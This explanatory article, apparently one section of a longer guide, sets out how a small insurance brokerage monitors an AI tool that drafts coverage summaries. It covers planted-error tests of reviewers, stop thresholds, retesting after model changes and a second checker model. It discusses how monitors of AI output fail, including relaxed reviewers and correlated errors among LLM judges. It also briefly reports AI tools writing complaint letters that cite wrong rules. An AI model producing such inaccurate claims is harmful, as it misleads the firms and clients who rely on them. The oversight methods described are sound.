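To find out which office it resembles, the brokerage puts 20 drafts with known errors into the reviewers' queue each month. Ten call for a full check and ten for a shorter one. Staff know about the scheme but not which drafts are planted. The planted drafts use invented clients, and software prevents anyone from sending them.

Suppose the brokers find eight of the ten errors in the full checks and five of the ten in the shorter ones. Their overall detection rate is 13 of 20, or 65%, with a 95% interval of roughly 43% to 82%. This is too few errors to show whether the two kinds of check differ in detection rate, since the interval is 49% to 94% for the full checks and 24% to 76% for the shorter ones. After four months at the same rate, the brokers would have found 52 of 80 errors, and the overall interval would narrow to about 54% to 75%.

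Even the rough figure makes the log more informative. If the brokers corrected eight real errors in the month, the model probably made about

8 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 12

and four got through. Taking the ends of the interval instead, the model made between 10 and 19 errors and between 2 and 11 reached clients. This is imprecise, but the edit rate alone gave the firm no estimate at all.

Airports have used the method for years. Screening software projects stored images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, partly because screeners miss more real threats when they rarely see any. Under EU rules, many airports retrain and retest screeners whose hit rate is too low. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found a hit rate of 88% at one airport. But screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% had a visible flaw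 or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For items projected onto loose belongings in a tray, the figure was 65%. A screener who has learned to spot fake images can therefore have a high hit rate and still be poor at spotting real guns.

The best errors to plant are copies of real ones from the log. Subtle omissions also work well. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and he had to delete important sentences to make the test hard enough. A £5,000 buildings limit on a factory would also be too easy to spot. In a coverage summary, someone could instead delete the condition that requires a working alarm and leave the rest correct.

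Planting false drafts is also likely to make reviewers look harder, because they encounter errors more often. Adding 20 false drafts to 400 real ones raises the share with errors from 3% to 7.6% (32 of 420). The extra care is welcome while the scheme runs, but the 65% may not hold in a month without plants.

The blind second checks test whether reviewers catch the model's own mistakes, which planted errors can't do. Over a year, the 480 summaries in the sample should contain about 14 errors. Suppose the second broker finds nine of them, and the first reviewer had already corrected six of those nine. The first reviewer's detection rate is then about 67%, close to the result from the planted errors. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out errors that both brokers miss. If the planted errors gave a rate of 90% and the second checks gave 40%, the firm should suspect that its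 planted errors are too easy to spot.

### Complaints, claims and the power to switch off

Complaints and refused claims arrive too late and too rarely to guide changes to the scheme. This example assumes that, in any year, one in a hundred clients with a wrong summary has a loss that exposes the error. If brokers detect 70% of wrong summaries, 43 still go out in the first year, and the chance that none of them leads to a complaint or refused claim by the end of that year is about 81%. If they detect only 40%, 86 go out and the chance is still 65%, so a first year without complaints or refused claims is weak evidence that brokers are checking carefully.

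A single complaint is still worth tracing. The log shows which model version produced the summary and who checked it, and the owner can search for other summaries of the same clause. A rise in complaints is harder to interpret. BareRock says in Financial Reporter that a growing number of complaint letters seem to come from AI tools that clients and claims companies use to look for gaps in a file, and that some cite the wrong rules.

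The owner sets the conditions for stopping the tool before anyone has a reason to argue about them. The tool is stopped at once if even one summary contains another client's details. It is also stopped at once if a summary invents an extension of cover, and stays off until the owner knows the cause. For ordinary errors, the limit is 14 corrections in a month. With 12 errors a month and 65% detection, the brokerage expects about eight corrections. Chance alone would produce 14 or more in about 3% of months, or once every three years. If the model's error rate doubled, the count would reach 14 in the first month about 69% of the time.

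The owner also investigates any month with two or fewer corrections, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The model may have improved, or tired reviewers may be missing errors, so the owner orders an extra batch of planted errors to find out which.

The brokerage can switch off the AI only if its brokers can write the summaries themselves. If a summary takes 40 minutes by hand, 400 take 267 hours, which is more time than four brokers can find at short notice. They would write the 80 high-risk ones first and send other clients the insurer's own summary where one exists. Kellogg and colleagues worry that staff will lose the skill altogether, and recommend regular practice at important tasks without AI. Two handwritten summaries per broker each month would be enough to show whether they still have the skill. The owner can also stop using the AI for just one insurer's wordings,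 which makes it easier to act early.

### What to retest when the supplier changes the model

A supplier can change a model without changing its name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers during August and early September of that year. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted it had taken too long to notice the problems. A brokerage that relies on its supplier to announce faults may therefore not learn of one for weeks.

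Chishti and colleagues tested their method on several Claude models, all of which now have successors, running each of 25 programming prompts three to five times. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed a test the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but identical prompts also gave varying results within a single day, so the failure may have been chance. The more useful finding from this small, manual trial is that database and login code stayed stable across models while structured output often broke, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

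The brokerage matches its tests to the change:

| What changed | What may go wrong | What the firm reruns |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model | Anything, including format and refusals | All 100 old files, three times each, and 40 recent ones |
| The firm's prompt | One error disappears and another appears | All 100 old files on the same model |
| An insurer's wording | The tool uses last year's clause | Files with the new wording, and some that should stay the same |
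| The type of client | The tests never covered it | New files for that trade, with new answer sheets |
| Nothing that anyone announced | The model has drifted | The same 20 files every week |

*AI Assurance* (2026) warns against changing the model and the prompt together, because a firm then can't tell which one caused a new error. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of files and a fresh one, so the brokerage includes 40 recent files. The fresh set is needed because staff gradually adjust their prompts until the fixed set passes, which makes the fixed set easier than real work.

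An update can raise the overall score and still make some summaries worse. Suppose the old model got 94 of the 100 files right and the new one gets 96. The log shows that the new model corrected five files but got three wrong that had been right, each time by leaving out an endorsement. The tool therefore fails the requirement for endorsements, and the owner should hold the update back if the supplier allows it. If not, the firm should fully check the summary of every file that contains an endorsement until it has fixed the prompt.

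*RADE* also proposes a quick measure of change, the share of requests to the model for which the type of outcome differs between versions. For the brokerage, the types are a summary, a request for a missing document and a referral to a broker. If 12 of the test files led to a document request with the old model and only four do with the new one, at least eight files need a closer look. The measure can't replace the answer sheets, because if the new model's summary gave a £500,000 limit as £50,000, the outcome would still be a summary and the change wouldn't be counted.

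The weekly run of 20 files detects only large changes. If drift causes errors in one file in ten, the run has an 88% chance of showing at least one of them. If the error rate rises from 3% to 6%, the run will usually show nothing new, and the firm depends on its monthly counts to detect the rise.

### Capability-based monitoring

The brokerage also uses the same model for renewal comparisons and claims letters. Kellogg and colleagues, writing about hospitals, propose grouping tasks by the capability they share, such as summarising, extracting facts or answering questions, instead of monitoring each task separately. Traditional medical software was trained for one task on data from one group of patients, and it predictably got worse as the patients changed. A large language model wasn't trained for any one hospital task, so its weaknesses are more likely to appear wherever staff use the same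 capability.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally loses information in each task, but too rarely for a pattern to show in any one of them. When the hospital pools reports of these losses from all three tasks, it finds that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. One fix to the input solves the problem in all three.

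Reviewing errors from different tasks together would transfer well to broking, because small firms have so few errors to learn from. Suppose that over a quarter the brokers find five omissions in coverage summaries, three in renewal comparisons and two in claims letters. Eight of the ten come from files longer than 80 pages, although such files are only 15% of the total. If length made no difference, the firm would expect one or two. A broker who looked only at the two claims letters would not see this pattern, which suggests that splitting long documents before they reach the model might remove most of the errors.

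Pooling does not show how serious an error's consequences are. An omission in an internal note and one in a client's summary may have the same cause, but only the second can leave a factory uninsured, so the thresholds for stopping should still be set separately for each task. Kellogg and colleagues likewise expect very high-risk uses to keep their own monitoring. Their proposal would not help a brokerage that uses one tool for one task. It is a framework without test results, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled which capabilities to measure or how often.

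### A second model that checks every file

In Financial Reporter, BareRock recommends that financial advisers use AI to check every file for completeness and structure. It also recommends keeping independent human checks at their present level, often 10% to 20% of cases, and aiming them at the advice most likely to go wrong. These human checks are in addition to the adviser's own work. BareRock says it can defend suitable advice with gaps in the paperwork, but not unsuitable advice with complete paperwork. It pays claims when advice is bad, so it has some reason to want good checks.

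At the brokerage, the second model would compare all 400 summaries with the policy documents. Litvak's test suggests that this would find many of the errors. The best system he tested, OpenAI's now superseded GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which is discouraging for anyone checking a summary.

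The brokerage can partly solve this problem by giving the checker a list of clauses to look for. The model can then answer a specific question, such as "Does the summary mention the unoccupancy condition in clause 14?", instead of having to notice an absence when asked "Is anything missing?" *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about software, where a reviewing model that sees only the code has nothing to compare it with. Here, the checker can compare the summary with the brokers' list, the policy and the endorsements. It may still miss a clause that the brokers forgot to list.

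Shared errors are a more serious one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If one such judge is wrong in 8 cases out of 100, an independent second judge would be wrong in fewer than one of those eight. This one would be wrong in about five. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues convert into an equivalent number of independent judges:

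3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but in Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different developers were about as correlated as those from the same developer. Adding weaker open models gave more independent evidence, although on one of the two datasets a vote among three leading models was still more accurate than the mixture's. Judging answers differs from comparing a summary with a policy, so the brokerage should measure for itself how much its models' errors overlap. The fairest test uses real errors from its own log, since planted ones may be easier for a model to spot.

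The checker also affects the people. The table shows how many of the 12 monthly errors would reach clients if brokers review everything that the checker doesn't flag and correct every error that it does:

| Errors the checker finds | Share of the rest that brokers find | Errors that reach clients |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 65% | 4.2 |
| 70% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 30%, because they relax | 2.5 |
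| 40% | 30%, because they relax | 5.0 |

If brokers review less carefully because they have a checker, a good checker still helps, but a mediocre one leaves clients worse off than no checker. The real results would probably be worse than the table's, because errors that are hard for the checker to catch are often hard for brokers too.

For this reason the brokerage runs the checker after a broker has approved a summary and before it goes out. Brokers then never see a green tick while reading, though some will relax anyway because they know a check follows. If the checker wrongly flags 10% of correct summaries, it raises about 39 false alarms a month. The owner has to watch how brokers handle these, because brokers who have dismissed 30 in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it.

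On present evidence, a second model is worth adding to check names, figures, dates and listed clauses, but having one is a poor reason to cut the brokers' review of the 80 riskiest summaries.

### Reviewers' time and smaller firms

The whole scheme takes about 130 hours a month, under the same invented assumptions:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| 80 full checks | 40 |
| 320 shorter checks | 53 |
| 40 blind second checks, at 20 minutes | 13 |
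| 20 planted errors, to write and to review | 12 |
| Tests, log and the owner's time | 12 |

That is about 33 hours for each of the four brokers, and roughly half the time it would take to write the summaries by hand. TLT warns that AI can produce recommendations faster than a firm's experts can assess them, and advises firms to work out this limit before they expand. A monthly cap on drafts, based on the hours available for review, would keep the review from becoming a formality as volume grows.

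Measurement takes 37 of the 130 hours. Spending those hours on review instead would add almost seven minutes to each of the shorter checks and might well catch more errors this month, but the firm wouldn't know whether it had, or whether the 320 summaries needed the extra time at all. It seems reasonable to measure heavily for the first six months and after each change of model, and to move some of the hours back to reviewing once the results are steady.

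A scaled-down version of the scheme wouldn't work for a firm of six people with 40 summaries a month. The firm would have about 14 errors a year, and a random sample of four summaries a month would contain an error only 11% of the time. A broker there should read every summary properly, which takes 20 hours a month at 30 minutes each, and keep the log in a spreadsheet.

Independent checks are also harder to arrange in a firm that size. BareRock's author had several consultancies blind-check files even when running an in-house team, to stop the team becoming complacent. Two small brokerages could do this cheaply by planting five errors in each other's queues every quarter, using invented clients to avoid sharing confidential data. After a year each would have 20 results, as many as the larger firm gets in a month. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals using the same models should pool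 what they learn. A brokers' association or a software supplier could do the same for insurance, with a shared set of test files and a list of the clauses each model tends to miss.
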